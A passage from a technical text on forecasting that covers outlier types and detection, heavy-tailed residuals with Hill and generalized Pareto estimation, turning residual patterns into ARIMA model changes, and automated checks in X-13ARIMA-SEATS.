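where $\tilde{e}$ is the median residual. The factor 1.483 makes the result match the standard deviation for normal data. Making a large residual even larger doesn't change this scale at all. The drawback is lower precision. With 200 normal residuals, the median-based scale has a standard error of about 8%, compared with 5% for the ordinary standard deviation. If it comes out 8% too low, the chance of a false alarm at 3.66 rises from 5% to about 14%.

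The median-based scale is most useful when there are several outliers, because they can mask one another. Suppose 19 of 20 residuals are ordinary (mean zero, average square 1) and one equals 10. The standard deviation is 2.4, and the outlier is 3.9 standard deviations from the mean, beyond the Bonferroni limit of 3.02. If one of the ordinary residuals is also changed to 10, the standard deviation rises to 3.2, both outliers are only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, and the check flags neither. On the median-based scale, both are still almost 9 units from the center.

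A residual can also be large because it comes from a volatile period. If the residuals show volatility clustering, the forecaster should first divide each one by the standard deviation that a GARCH model estimates for that time.

### Types of outlier

Chen and Liu distinguish four types of event by their effect on the series:

- An **additive outlier** changes a single observation. A typing error is the typical case.
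- A **level shift** changes every observation from some date on by the same amount, as when a competitor closes for good.
- A **temporary change** starts at full size and then fades. Chen and Liu recommend assuming that 70% of the effect remains after each period.
- An **innovational outlier** is an unusually large random shock, which affects later values in the same way as any other shock to the series.

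The effect of an innovational outlier depends on the series. In a random walk, a shock shifts all later values by its full amount, so an innovational outlier is the same as a level shift. If the values scatter independently around a fixed mean, an innovational outlier is the same as an additive outlier. If each value is half the previous one plus a shock, an innovational outlier of 10 adds 10 to the current value, 5 to the next and 2.5 to the one after that.

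The forecasting rule determines what trace each event leaves in the residuals. For an event of size 10 in a series of 200 values, ignoring the ordinary noise, the traces are:

| Event | Residuals of the naive forecast | Residuals of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | +10, then -10 | About +10 once |
| Level shift halfway through | +10 once | -5 before the shift, +5 after it |
| Temporary change | +10, -3, -2.1, -1.5, ... | About +10, +7, +5, +3, ... |
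| Innovational outlier | +10 once, if the series is a random walk | About +10 once, if the series scatters around a fixed mean |

A bad record causes two errors in the naive forecast, which first misses the record and then uses it as the next forecast. After a level shift, the naive forecast adapts in one period. The mean forecast never adapts, so its residuals stay on one side of zero for long stretches. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, a level shift of 2 halfway through the series gives these residuals a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.5.

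Chen and Liu show that when an outlier is the last observation, its estimated effect is the same for all four outlier types, so the forecaster cannot identify the type from the data. This is a problem for the naive forecast, which depends entirely on that observation. If the final residual is +10 because of a level shift, the naive forecast is still right, but if it is +10 because of a typing error, every forecast is 10 too high. To find out which, the forecaster has to check the record or wait for the next value.

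Older outliers do less harm to the point forecast. Chen and Liu (1993), in a companion article on forecasting, cite work by Hillmer and Ledolter showing that additive outliers leave point forecasts largely unaffected unless they occur near the date of the forecast, though prediction intervals are quite sensitive to them. With exponential smoothing at $\alpha = 0.5$, a recording error of 10 moves the next forecast by 5, the one after by 2.5 and the one after that by 1.25.

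### One bad record in a random walk

A single additive outlier can also make a forecaster choose the wrong model. Suppose a series is a random walk whose shocks have a standard deviation of 1, and the naive forecast leaves 200 residuals. One value in the middle of the series is recorded 10 too high, which adds 10 to one residual and subtracts 10 from the next.

Without the error, the squared residuals would add up to about 200. The two affected residuals add another 200, for a total of 400. In the numerator of $r_1$, the product of the two is about -100, and the other products roughly cancel. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore

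$$r_1 \approx \frac{-100}{400} = -0.25$$

The lag-1 autocorrelation of -0.25 is outside the plot limits of ±0.14, and the Ljung-Box statistic at lag 1 is 12.7, against a critical value of 3.84. A forecaster who looked only at the test would conclude that the naive forecast had left out a moving average term. An autocorrelation of -0.25 implies a weight of -0.27 on the previous shock, which corresponds to simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.73$. By the formulas in an earlier section, switching to this smoothing should reduce the mean squared error by about 7%. On new data without bad records, it would increase the mean squared error by about 8%, because the naive forecast is already the best forecast for a random walk.

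The bad record also doubles the variance of the residuals, so a normal 95% interval widens from ±1.96 to ±2.77 and contains 99.4% of future values. Like the outliers in an earlier section, it can hide real autocorrelation. A correlation of 0.2 at lag 12 would show up as about 0.1, inside the plot limits.

A plot of the residuals over time shows that the autocorrelation comes from two neighbouring values of about +10 and -10, far outside the rest. Correcting the record removes it. The rank version of the Ljung-Box test is also a good check, because in it the two residuals contribute only -0.015 to the lag-1 autocorrelation.

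### Detecting outliers and refitting the model

When a model's weights are estimated, outliers distort them, and the distorted weights make the outliers harder to find. Chen and Liu's procedure alternates between finding outliers and estimating the weights.

It starts from the trace that an outlier of size 1 would leave in the residuals, written $x_t$. For an additive outlier and the naive forecast, $x_t$ is 1, then -1, then zero. Regressing the residuals on the trace gives the estimated size of the outlier and a test statistic:

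$$\hat{\omega} = \frac{\sum e_t x_t}{\sum x_t^2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\hat{\omega}}{\hat{\sigma}}\sqrt{\sum x_t^2}$$

For the bad record above, the additive estimate is $(10 - (-10))/2 = 10$ and $\tau$ is 14.1. Treating the first residual as a level shift also gives an estimate of 10, but $\tau$ is only 10 because that estimate does not use the second residual. The statistic is larger for the additive outlier, which is the correct type.

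The full procedure has three stages:

1. Fit the model and calculate $\tau$ for every type at every date. If the largest exceeds a critical value, subtract that outlier's effect and search again. When the search finds nothing more, refit the model to the adjusted series and repeat until a new fit reveals no further outliers.
2. Estimate the sizes of all the outliers together in one regression. Drop the weakest if it is below the critical value, and re-estimate the others. Refit the model to the adjusted series, and repeat until the residual standard deviation settles.
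3. Keep the model's weights fixed and search the original series again from the beginning, testing the outliers together as in stage 2.

The joint regression handles outliers that are close together. If two consecutive records are both too high by 10, the naive forecast's residuals are +10, 0 and -10. Testing each record separately gives an estimate of only 5 for each, while the joint regression gives the correct 10.

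Chen and Liu tested the procedure on 500 simulated series of 100 values for each case. In the results below, each series follows the model for which simple exponential smoothing is the best forecast and contains one additive outlier. The outlier's size is given in standard deviations of the noise, and a detection is correct only if both the date and the type are right.

| Critical value | Detected, size 3 | Detected, size 4 | Detected, size 5 | False outliers per series |
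|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 88% | 99% | 100% | About 5 |
| 2.50 | 80% | 98% | 99% | About 2 |
| 3.00 | 62% | 92% | 99% | 0.3 |
| 3.50 | 40% | 80% | 97% | 0.1 or fewer |

They recommend a critical value of 3 for series of 100 to 200 values, somewhat less for shorter series and more for longer ones. This is lower than the Bonferroni limit, so the procedure detects more real outliers but also flags a false one in perhaps every third or fourth series. An even lower critical value can make prediction intervals too narrow. With an outlier of size 5 and a critical value of 2.25, the procedure removed so many ordinary values that the estimated standard deviation averaged 0.70 instead of 1. It averaged 0.94 with a critical value of 3, and 1.30 with no outlier adjustment.

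Level shifts were harder to detect in some models. When each value depended on the previous one with a weight of 0.6, the procedure with a critical value of 3 found only 22% of level shifts of size 3. When a level shift of size 5 was left unadjusted, the estimated weight averaged 0.90, so a forecaster would have expected each random shock to last much longer than it does.

The outliers that the procedure finds also depend on which types it allows. Chen and Liu applied it to the monthly sales of American variety stores from 1967 to 1979. When they allowed only additive and innovational outliers, it found six, including three in consecutive months from April 1976. When they also allowed level shifts and temporary changes, it found only three in all. A single level shift in April 1976, a fall in sales of about 16%, replaced the three consecutive outliers, and the residual standard deviation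 was 10% lower.

### Heavy tails can look like outliers

Chen and Liu used normal noise in their simulations but also tried exponentially distributed noise. With the exponential noise, they found that the procedure could identify extreme values but couldn't distinguish outliers from ordinary values of that distribution. Heavy tails cause the same problem. If 200 residuals follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, about five are beyond 3.66 on the median-based scale, although none has a special cause.

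Sample kurtosis doesn't separate the two explanations either. The bad record in the random walk raises the excess kurtosis of otherwise normal residuals from zero to about 24, and a heavy tail can produce the same figure. López-de-Lacalle's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series*, the manual for an R package based on Chen and Liu's procedure, gives an example with monthly fruit prices in the euro area from 1995 to 2013. A Jarque-Bera test rejected normality because of excess kurtosis, but no longer did so after the model allowed for two additive outliers and two level shifts. The second model also had different autoregressive and moving average terms, so the outliers may not explain the whole change. One of the level shifts was in January 2002, when euro notes and coins came into use, which is a possible cause to investigate.

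The kurtosis of a heavy-tailed distribution may be infinite. Many heavy tails follow a power law, in which the probability of an error larger than $x$ is roughly proportional to $x^{-a}$ when $x$ is large. The exponent $a$ is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, errors beyond 10 are an eighth as common as errors beyond 5. As Meerschaert and Scheffler (1998) explain, if the size of the error is raised to a power above the tail index, its average is infinite. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, so it is infinite for any index below 4. The kurtosis computed from a sample is always finite, but it depends on the few largest values and tends to keep growing as the series gets longer.

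The gap between the largest error and the second largest is more informative. Under a power law with index $a$, the probability that the largest error is more than $c$ times the second largest is $c^{-a}$. With an index of 3, the largest is more than twice the second largest one time in eight, and more than five times one time in 125. A single error that far above the others is probably an isolated event, while a gradual decline in size from the largest error down suggests a heavy tail. For the naive forecast, a pair of errors such as +10 and -10 counts as one event. A documented cause is better evidence than either pattern.

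### The Hill estimator

To estimate the tail index, the forecaster sorts the absolute residuals from largest to smallest, $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and chooses how many to use, $k$. The Hill estimator is the average logarithm of their ratios to the next one down:

$$\hat{\xi} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}$$

The estimated tail index is $1/\hat{\xi}$. If the five largest errors are 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.2 and the sixth is 4, the logarithms of the five errors divided by the sixth are 0.69, 0.41, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.05. Their average, $\hat{\xi}$, is 0.30, which gives an index of about 3.4.

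The method works because, under an exact power law, these logarithms behave like draws from an exponential distribution with mean $\xi = 1/a$. The standard error of the index is about $a/\sqrt{k}$. For an index of 3 estimated from the 20 largest errors, that is $3/\sqrt{20} = 0.67$, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 4.3. This interval is too wide to establish whether the variance is infinite (an index of 2 or less) or the kurtosis is finite (an index above 4).

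This uncertainty has a large effect on estimates of rare errors. Suppose the 20 largest of 200 absolute residuals all exceed 2. The power law puts the size that only one error in 1,000 exceeds at

$$2 \times \left(\frac{20/200}{0.001}\right)^{1/a} = 2 \times 100^{1/a}$$

which is 9.3 for an index of 3. For an index of 4.3 it is 5.8, and for an index of 1.7 it is 30.

The estimate also depends on the choice of $k$. A small $k$ makes it very uncertain, while a large $k$ includes errors from the middle of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold. Analysts usually plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a range in which it is stable. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, show that this plot works well mainly when the data are very close to an exact power law. In other cases, such as one simulated series of 5,000 values, it can be nearly impossible to read.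 They recommend also drawing it with a logarithmic scale for $k$, which gives more room to the small values of $k$ where the estimate is usually most accurate.

The estimator assumes a heavy tail and can't test for one. For 200 normal residuals, the 20 largest give an index of about 4.7, although a normal distribution's tail falls faster than any power law. Adding the bad record of size 10 lowers the estimate to about 2.8, which a forecaster could easily mistake for evidence of a heavy tail. Forecasters should therefore deal with errors that have a known cause before estimating the index.

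### Fitting the tail above a threshold

The generalized Pareto distribution can describe light tails as well as heavy ones. The forecaster picks a threshold $u$ and models only the amounts $y$ by which errors exceed it:

$$P(\text{excess} > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ means a power-law tail with index $1/\xi$. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\beta}$, which is the limit for normal errors. A negative $\xi$ means errors have a maximum possible size. *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) introduced an early method for estimating upper tails under a condition that all common continuous distributions meet.

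This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of the usual estimate of $\xi$ as $(1+\xi)^2$ divided by the number of exceedances, compared with $\xi^2$ divided by the same number for the Hill estimator. With $\xi = 1/3$ and 20 exceedances, the standard errors are 0.30 and 0.07, so the generalized Pareto fit can't rule out a light tail. The Hill estimator looks more precise only because it assumes a heavy tail.

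Belzile and Davison suggest 20 exceedances as a rough minimum and review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. Too low a threshold biases the fit by including ordinary errors, while too high a threshold leaves too few extremes. If the distribution fits above one threshold, it should also fit, with the same $\xi$, above any higher one, so analysts often pick the lowest threshold above which the estimate of $\xi$ stays stable.

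Sometimes the estimate of the shape parameter $\xi$ never settles as the threshold rises. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) describes 154 measurements of the River Nidd in England, for which low thresholds give a $\xi$ of about 0.5, implying floods with no upper limit and infinite variance, while high thresholds give about -0.5, implying a maximum possible flood. The paper's method resamples the exceedances of each candidate threshold many times, fits the distribution to each resample, and picks the threshold with the smallest average gap on a Q-Q plot. The paper also reports that the usual confidence intervals for extreme values, which treat the chosen threshold as known, contain the true value considerably less often than they should. Repeating the choice of threshold within the resampling brought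 coverage close to its target.

### Model the variance first, then the tail

These standard errors assume that the forecast errors are independent, but volatility clustering puts many of the largest ones in the same few turbulent periods. If the 20 largest errors come from five such periods, they may contain little more information than five independent errors, and the standard error of a tail index of 3 would be closer to 1.3 than 0.67. Drees and colleagues note that the Hill estimator still approaches the right value in a long series under several kinds of dependence, but this helps little when there are few extremes.

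As the previous section showed, changing variance also produces a heavy tail of its own. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, therefore separate the two sources of large losses. First they fit a GARCH model, with an autoregression for the mean, to the latest 1,000 daily returns and divide each residual by its estimated standard deviation. Then they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the 100 largest standardized losses. If $k$ of $n$ standardized losses exceed the threshold $u$, the level that a loss stays below with probability $q$ is

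$$z_q = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-q}{k/n}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

Multiplying $z_q$ by tomorrow's estimated standard deviation and adding the expected loss (usually close to zero) gives the limit for tomorrow's loss.

For a 1,000-day stretch of the S&P index that includes the crash of October 1987, the estimates were $u = 1.215$, $\xi = 0.224$ and $\beta = 0.568$. These give a 95% limit of 1.64 standard deviations, the same as for a normal distribution, but a 99% limit of 2.93 instead of 2.33 and a 99.5% limit of 3.64 instead of 2.58. For gains, the estimate of $\xi$ was -0.096, so only the losses showed a heavy tail. A symmetric distribution such as Student's t could not have represented this difference.

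McNeil and Frey chose 100 exceedances after simulating samples of 1,000 values from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. For the 99% limit, the generalized Pareto estimate was reliable with more than about 50 exceedances. The Hill estimate did well up to about 70 and then deteriorated quickly. Both were more accurate than taking the limit directly from the sorted values.

They then tested the method on five financial series, recalculating the limits each day from the previous 1,000 days. The table shows how many days had a loss beyond the 99% limit:

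| Series | Expected | Two-step method | GARCH, normal errors | GARCH, t errors | Tail fitted to raw returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P index | 74 | 73 | 104 | 78 | 86 |
| DAX index | 51 | 55 | 74 | 61 | 59 |
| BMW shares | 51 | 48 | 86 | 52 | 55 |
| Dollar-pound exchange rate | 33 | 35 | 56 | 40 | 35 |
| Gold price | 34 | 25 | 43 | 29 | 25 |

Across all five series and three limits (95%, 99% and 99.5%), the two-step method came closest to the expected number in 11 of 15 cases. A test at the 5% level never rejected the two-step method or the GARCH model with t errors, but it rejected the GARCH model with normal errors 11 times and the tail fitted to raw returns three times. A forecaster whose GARCH software offers t errors may therefore gain only a little from a separate tail fit, mostly when losses and gains have different tails.

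The test is also based only on the number of large losses, which makes the tail fitted to raw returns look better than it should. That method's limit adjusts slowly when volatility rises, so losses tended to exceed it several times in a row during turbulent periods.

The average size of the losses beyond the limit is harder to estimate than their frequency. The GARCH model with normal errors underestimated the average size significantly in every case. The two-step method did so in four of the 15 cases, all at the 99% and 99.5% limits. Money set aside for rare losses may therefore fail to cover some of them, even when the amount is based on a fitted heavy tail.

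Most business series are too short for this approach. Five years of monthly data give 60 residuals, and the 20 largest in absolute value include some of only about one standard deviation, which are too small to belong to the tail. A forecaster with many similar series can standardize the residuals of each and pool them, provided the series have similar tails and don't all have their extreme months at the same time.

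## Which residual pattern calls for which change of model?

Once a forecaster has dealt with bad records and isolated events, any pattern left in the residuals is a reason to consider a different model. The pattern often shows which change to make, and sometimes that change is a switch to another simple rule.

Box and Jenkins treated model building as a cycle in which the forecaster chooses a tentative model, estimates it, checks it, and uses the result to choose the next one. *Model Diagnostic Checking*, a chapter of their book, describes two kinds of check. The first, fitting a slightly larger model, works only if the forecaster can guess where the current one is likely to fail. The second, examining the residuals, doesn't require that guess, so it can suggest which larger model to try.

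On each pass, the forecaster should make the smallest change that removes the pattern. Every extra weight adds estimation error, and if the forecaster makes several changes at once, it is hard to tell which helped.

### Turning a residual pattern into a model

The naive forecast's residual is the latest change in the series, $e_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. In the earlier example of 200 residuals with $r_1 = -0.40$, the residuals were consistent with a moving average:

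$$e_t = \varepsilon_t - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Substituting $y_t - y_{t-1}$ for $e_t$ gives a model for the series itself:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

This is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. The three numbers are the counts of autoregressive weights, differencing steps (each replaces every value with its change from the one before), and moving average weights.

The next shock averages zero, so the forecast is $\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = y_t - 0.5\,\varepsilon_t$. The latest shock is the error of this model's own previous forecast, $\varepsilon_t = y_t - \hat{y}_{t|t-1}$. Therefore

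$$\hat{y}_{t+1|t} = y_t - 0.5\,(y_t - \hat{y}_{t|t-1}) = 0.5\,y_t + 0.5\,\hat{y}_{t|t-1}$$

which is simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.5$. If the last forecast was 100 and the actual value was 110, the new forecast is 105, while the naive forecast would be 110. This is the change that removes 20% of the mean squared error (MSE) in the earlier calculation.

In general, a weight of $-\theta$ on the previous shock corresponds to $\alpha = 1 - \theta$, and the naive forecast's residuals have $r_1 = -\theta/(1+\theta^2)$:

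| Best $\alpha$ | $r_1$ of the naive forecast's residuals |
|---|---|
| 1 (the naive forecast) | 0 |
| 0.8 | -0.19 |
| 0.5 | -0.40 |
| 0.2 | -0.49 |
| 0 (a constant) | -0.50 |

A positive $r_1$ means that changes tend to continue, and no $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 can represent that. Suppose instead that the residuals follow an autoregression, $e_t = 0.5\,e_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Substitution gives

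$$y_t = y_{t-1} + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t$$

or ARIMA(1,1,0). If the series has just risen from 100 to 110, the next forecasts are 115 and 117.5, and they level off at 120.

Substitution also works for a model that already has weights, but only for finding the form of the new model. All the weights then need to be estimated again together, because the old ones were partly making up for what the model lacked.

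### When the remedy is another simple rule

Suppose a series consists of independent noise around a fixed level, $y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, and the forecaster uses the naive forecast. The residual is

$$e_t = \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Suppose a series consists of independent shocks with variance $\sigma^2$ around a constant mean. The naive forecast's residual is then the current shock minus the previous one, so its variance is $2\sigma^2$. Neighbouring residuals share one shock with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-\sigma^2$ and their lag-1 autocorrelation is $r_1 = -0.5$. With 100 residuals, the Ljung-Box statistic at lag 1 would be about 26, against a 5% critical value of 3.84. Although the naive forecast fails the test by a wide margin, the best forecast is just the average of the $T$ past values. Its MSE is $\sigma^2(1 + 1/T)$, about half that of the naive forecast.

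Statisticians call this mistake over-differencing. Correcting the naive forecast with past residuals would do worse than using the mean forecast. The product formula in an earlier section gives an MSE of $1.5\sigma^2$ for the best correction from the last residual and $1.09\sigma^2$ for the best correction from the last ten. With 100 observations, estimating those ten weights raises the MSE from $1.09\sigma^2$ to about $1.19\sigma^2$, while the mean forecast, with one estimated constant, has an MSE of $1.01\sigma^2$.

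The lag-1 autocorrelation, $r_1$, can't always identify over-differencing on its own. With 100 residuals and a true value of -0.5, its standard error is about 0.07. A series whose best $\alpha$ is 0.4 has an $r_1$ of -0.44, which is within one standard error of -0.5. It is better to estimate the moving average weight $\theta$ and check whether it is close to 1.

Seasonal adjustment software automates this check. The U.S. Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual* (2017) describes two procedures for choosing a model, PICKMDL and AUTOMDL. PICKMDL rejects a differenced model if its nonseasonal $\theta$ values sum to more than 0.9. AUTOMDL acts only if the sum is within 0.001 of 1. It then removes one difference and one moving average weight and adds a constant, which turns ARIMA(0,1,1) into the mean forecast.

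The seasonal naive forecast can fail in the same way. If each calendar month has its own fixed level plus independent noise, the residuals are $\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t-12}$, and $r_{12} = -0.5$. A better forecast for each January is the average of past Januaries. With five years of data, this reduces the MSE from $2\sigma^2$ to $1.2\sigma^2$, or by 40%, and the reduction approaches 50% as the history grows. When PICKMDL detects this pattern, it keeps the model but prints a warning that suggests fixed seasonal effects.

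When a forecaster uses the mean forecast for a random walk, the residuals stay on one side of zero for long stretches, so their autocorrelations start near 1 and decline slowly. The remedy is to difference the series, which for a pure random walk means using the naive forecast. AUTOMDL differences the series if a model predicts each value from the previous one with a weight above about 0.95. A level shift also produces slowly declining autocorrelations, so the forecaster should plot the series before differencing it.

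### Common patterns and the smallest change to try

| Pattern in the residuals | Likely cause | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differs from zero | Steady drift | Add the mean residual to each forecast |
| Positive $r_1$, naive forecast | Changes tend to continue | Add a fraction of the latest change |
| Negative $r_1$, naive forecast | Changes partly reverse | Simple exponential smoothing, or the mean forecast if $r_1$ is near -0.5 |
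| Positive spikes at lags 12 and 24, naive forecast | Yearly season | Add last year's change for the same month |
| Slow decay, mean forecast | The level wanders | The naive forecast |
| Correlation with an outside variable | Missing predictor | Add that variable at the lag where the correlation appears |
| Correlated squares | Changing variance | Keep the point forecast and use GARCH for the intervals |
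| Nonlinear dependence | A threshold or a curve | Add one threshold or one squared term |

If several patterns appear together, the forecaster should fix the point forecast before modelling the variance, because a missing nonlinear term can also make the squared residuals correlated, as an earlier section showed.

The seasonal change in the table comes from substitution too. If each residual of the naive forecast resembles the one 12 months earlier, then $e_t = e_{t-12} + \varepsilon_t$, which gives

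$$y_t = y_{t-1} + (y_{t-12} - y_{t-13}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose sales fell from 100 last December to 80 in January, and this December they were 110. The forecast for next January is 90. The seasonal naive forecast would be 80, which leaves out the rise since last year, and the naive forecast would be 110, which leaves out the seasonal drop.

This rule has no weights to estimate, but it can over-difference a series with a stable seasonal pattern. AUTOMDL therefore starts from the airline model, which has the same two differences plus one moving average weight at lag 1 and another at lag 12. The two weights determine how quickly the forecast adapts to changes in the level and the seasonal pattern, much as $\alpha$ does in simple exponential smoothing.

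A forecaster can look for a missing predictor by correlating the residuals with an outside variable at several lags. Bacher, Bergsteinsson and colleagues (2021), in *onlineforecast*, recommend this check along with scatter plots of the residuals against other variables. In their example, they forecast a building's hourly heating demand from temperature forecasts. A daily pattern remains in the residuals, which they remedy by adding a daily curve built from sine and cosine terms.

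Buildings also respond slowly to the weather. Instead of giving each past hour's temperature its own weight, Bacher and colleagues smooth the temperature $u_t$ with a single parameter:

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + (1-a)\,u_t$$

In one fit, the best value of $a$ was 0.89, so about half the effect of a temperature change arrives within six hours.

An outside variable can also correlate with the residuals by chance, especially if both are autocorrelated. If the two are unrelated and each follows an autoregression with a weight of 0.8, the correct limits for their correlation are about twice as wide as the usual $\pm 2/\sqrt{T}$. Removing the residuals' own autocorrelation first avoids this problem. The variable must also be available when the forecaster needs it. A shop knows what it will charge next month, but a heating forecast relies on a weather forecast, whose errors add to those of the heating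 model.

### Adding one term as a test

After choosing a change, the forecaster can test it by overfitting, which means adding one more term, as in the earlier example of 35 colour measurements. *Model Diagnostics* supports keeping the smaller model if the extra weight is insignificant and the weights that both models share hardly change. In the colour data, the weight on the previous value went from 0.57 to 0.52, a change well below its standard error of 0.14. The smaller model also had the better (lower) AIC, at 216.2 against 217.8.

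Adding an autoregressive and a moving average weight at the same time can make the test useless. Even white noise, $y_t = \varepsilon_t$, satisfies

$$y_t = c\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - c\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

for any $c$, because the two added terms cancel. The data therefore can't determine $c$. When Cryer and Chan added one weight of each type to the colour model, the three estimates were 0.22, 0.27 and 0.30, with standard errors between 1.1 and 2.1. None was significant, although the previous value clearly helps to predict the next one.

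One recommendation is to add terms one type at a time, choosing the type based on the pattern in the residuals. If a model with one moving average weight leaves a residual correlation at lag 2, the next model to try has two moving average weights. Adding an autoregressive weight instead would change the correlations at many lags when only one needs correcting.

### Fitting a second model to the residuals

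A forecaster can also leave the first model unchanged and fit a second one to its residuals. The hybrid forecast adds the second model's forecast of the residual to the first model's forecast. Bacher and colleagues suggest using an autoregression as the second model if the residuals of their regression are autocorrelated. They describe this as roughly equivalent to adding a moving average part, which their software doesn't offer.

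With the naive forecast as the first model and an autoregression with weight $\phi$ as the second, the hybrid forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{T+1|T} = y_T + \phi\,(y_T - y_{T-1})$$

This is the ARIMA(1,1,0) forecast from above. A hybrid can add something new if its second model is nonlinear, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees. The first model then fits the level and seasonal pattern, and the second can fit any thresholds, curves and interactions between outside variables.

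Fitting a second model to the first model's residuals can be less accurate than fitting both together if the first model has estimated weights. In the earlier example of a regression on the previous value, the estimated weight absorbed much of the errors' autocorrelation and left residuals with an $r_1$ of only 0.12. In a long series, a second model that uses only the latest residual would reduce the MSE by 1.4%, and one that uses the latest two would reduce it by 6.8%. Estimating the regression weight and the error autocorrelation together would reduce it by 7.8%. The naive forecast avoids this problem because it has no estimated weights to distort.

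Flexible first models cause a further difficulty. If the first model fits the past too closely, its residuals are smaller than its forecast errors and may follow a different pattern. The second model should then learn from forecast errors on data that the first model had not seen. Even then, it may fit noise, so the forecaster should compare the hybrid with the first model alone on new data. (The next section covers whether hybrids are more accurate.)

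### Residual checks in automated forecasting

Automated systems often choose models without checking residuals. *Review of Automated Time Series Forecasting Pipelines* (Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues, 2022) covers 63 articles and reports that residual checks were sporadic and limited to statistical methods. It describes three systems that test for autocorrelation, one with Box-Pierce and two with Ljung-Box, and recommends adding automated residual analysis to machine learning systems as well.

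Most of the systems instead search for the model with the best score. The ARIMA procedure of Hyndman and Khandakar first uses a stationarity test to determine how many times to difference the series. It then fits four starting models, picks the one with the lowest AIC, and varies that model's numbers of weights by one until the AIC stops falling. This search accounts for leftover autocorrelation indirectly, because a weight that removes it improves the fit. But as Meisenbacher and colleagues point out, AIC values are not comparable between models that are differenced a different number of times. AIC therefore can't be used to choose between the naive and mean forecasts, and a check for over-differencing is still useful.

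AUTOMDL combines a model search with residual checks. It first fits the airline model as a default and records the Ljung-Box result (over 24 lags for monthly data) and the mean and standard deviation of the residuals. It then searches for a rival using a version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra weights more heavily than AIC. The comparison favours the default. If the default needs no more outlier corrections than the rival, and its Ljung-Box p-value is both above 0.25 and higher than the rival's, the program keeps the default even if its residual standard deviation is up to 1.3% larger.

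If the preferred model has a Ljung-Box p-value below 0.025 and outlier detection is on, the program lowers the outlier threshold by 14% and tries again. For ten years of monthly data, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 3.30. Lowering it makes sense if undetected outliers caused the failure, but it also risks making the prediction intervals too narrow. If the next p-value is below 0.01, the program switches to a larger model with three autoregressive and two moving average weights.

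The final checks add a constant if the mean of the residuals is more than 2.5 standard errors from zero. By default, they also drop a model's highest-order weight if it is less than one standard error from zero. This threshold is much more lenient than a 5% test, which is too strict for forecasting, as discussed in an earlier section.

PICKMDL goes through a list of models that the user supplies and by default takes the first acceptable one. An acceptable model must pass the over-differencing check, have a Ljung-Box p-value above 5%, and have an average error below 15% over the last three years. The 15% limit is the same for every series, so a model with an average error of 10% can pass even if the naive forecast's average error is 3%. Unless the user asks for out-of-sample forecasts, the errors come from a model fitted to data that includes those three years.

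### Deciding when to change the model

After choosing a model, a forecaster has to decide how often to reconsider it. Statistics Norway's *x13 pickmdl*, for example, lets users choose a model at one date and then hold it fixed. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, proposes changing a model's form only if the expected savings exceed the cost:

$$K \cdot \max(\Delta, 0) \cdot c_S > c_R$$

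Here $\Delta$ is the current model's average error minus that of the best alternative, measured on recent data held back from fitting. $K$ is the number of future periods that would benefit, $c_S$ is the cost of one unit of error per period, and $c_R$ is the cost of the change, including staff time and the disruption from less stable forecasts. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, $K$ is 12 months and a unit of error costs €1,000 a month, the change is worth €600 and is justified only if it costs less than that.

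Katz suggests monitoring statistics that are easy to compute, such as residual autocorrelation, and comparing alternative models only when one of these statistics crosses a limit. This rule then determines whether to switch, so a failed residual test alone does not justify a new model.

Katz tested several policies on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, using a family of up to 12 exponential smoothing models. Each policy re-estimated the weights every month and made forecasts three months ahead at 36 successive dates, using the latest 36 observations each time. A scheduled search chose the model form with the lowest value of a version of AIC on all 36 observations. The triggered policy ran this search whenever a model was eight months old. It also compared models every six months on the latest 12 observations, and switched to the most accurate one if its scaled error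 was more than 0.8 below the current model's. An error of 1 on this scale equals the seasonal naive forecast's average absolute residual.

| When the policy searched | Searches per series | Error relative to monthly search | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 36 | 1.0000 | 100% |
| Every 4 months | 9 | 1.0000 | 28% |
| Every 8 months | 5 | 1.0006 | 17% |
| Every 12 months | 3 | 1.0022 | 11% |
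| When triggered, or after 8 months | 5.1 | 1.0022 | 28% |
| Only at the start | 1 | 1.0087 | 6% |

Never reconsidering the form increased the error by less than 1%, so a trigger for reconsidering it could have reduced the error only slightly. Every policy began with the best of the 12 forms according to the same version of AIC, so this result doesn't show that any simple model would have done as well.

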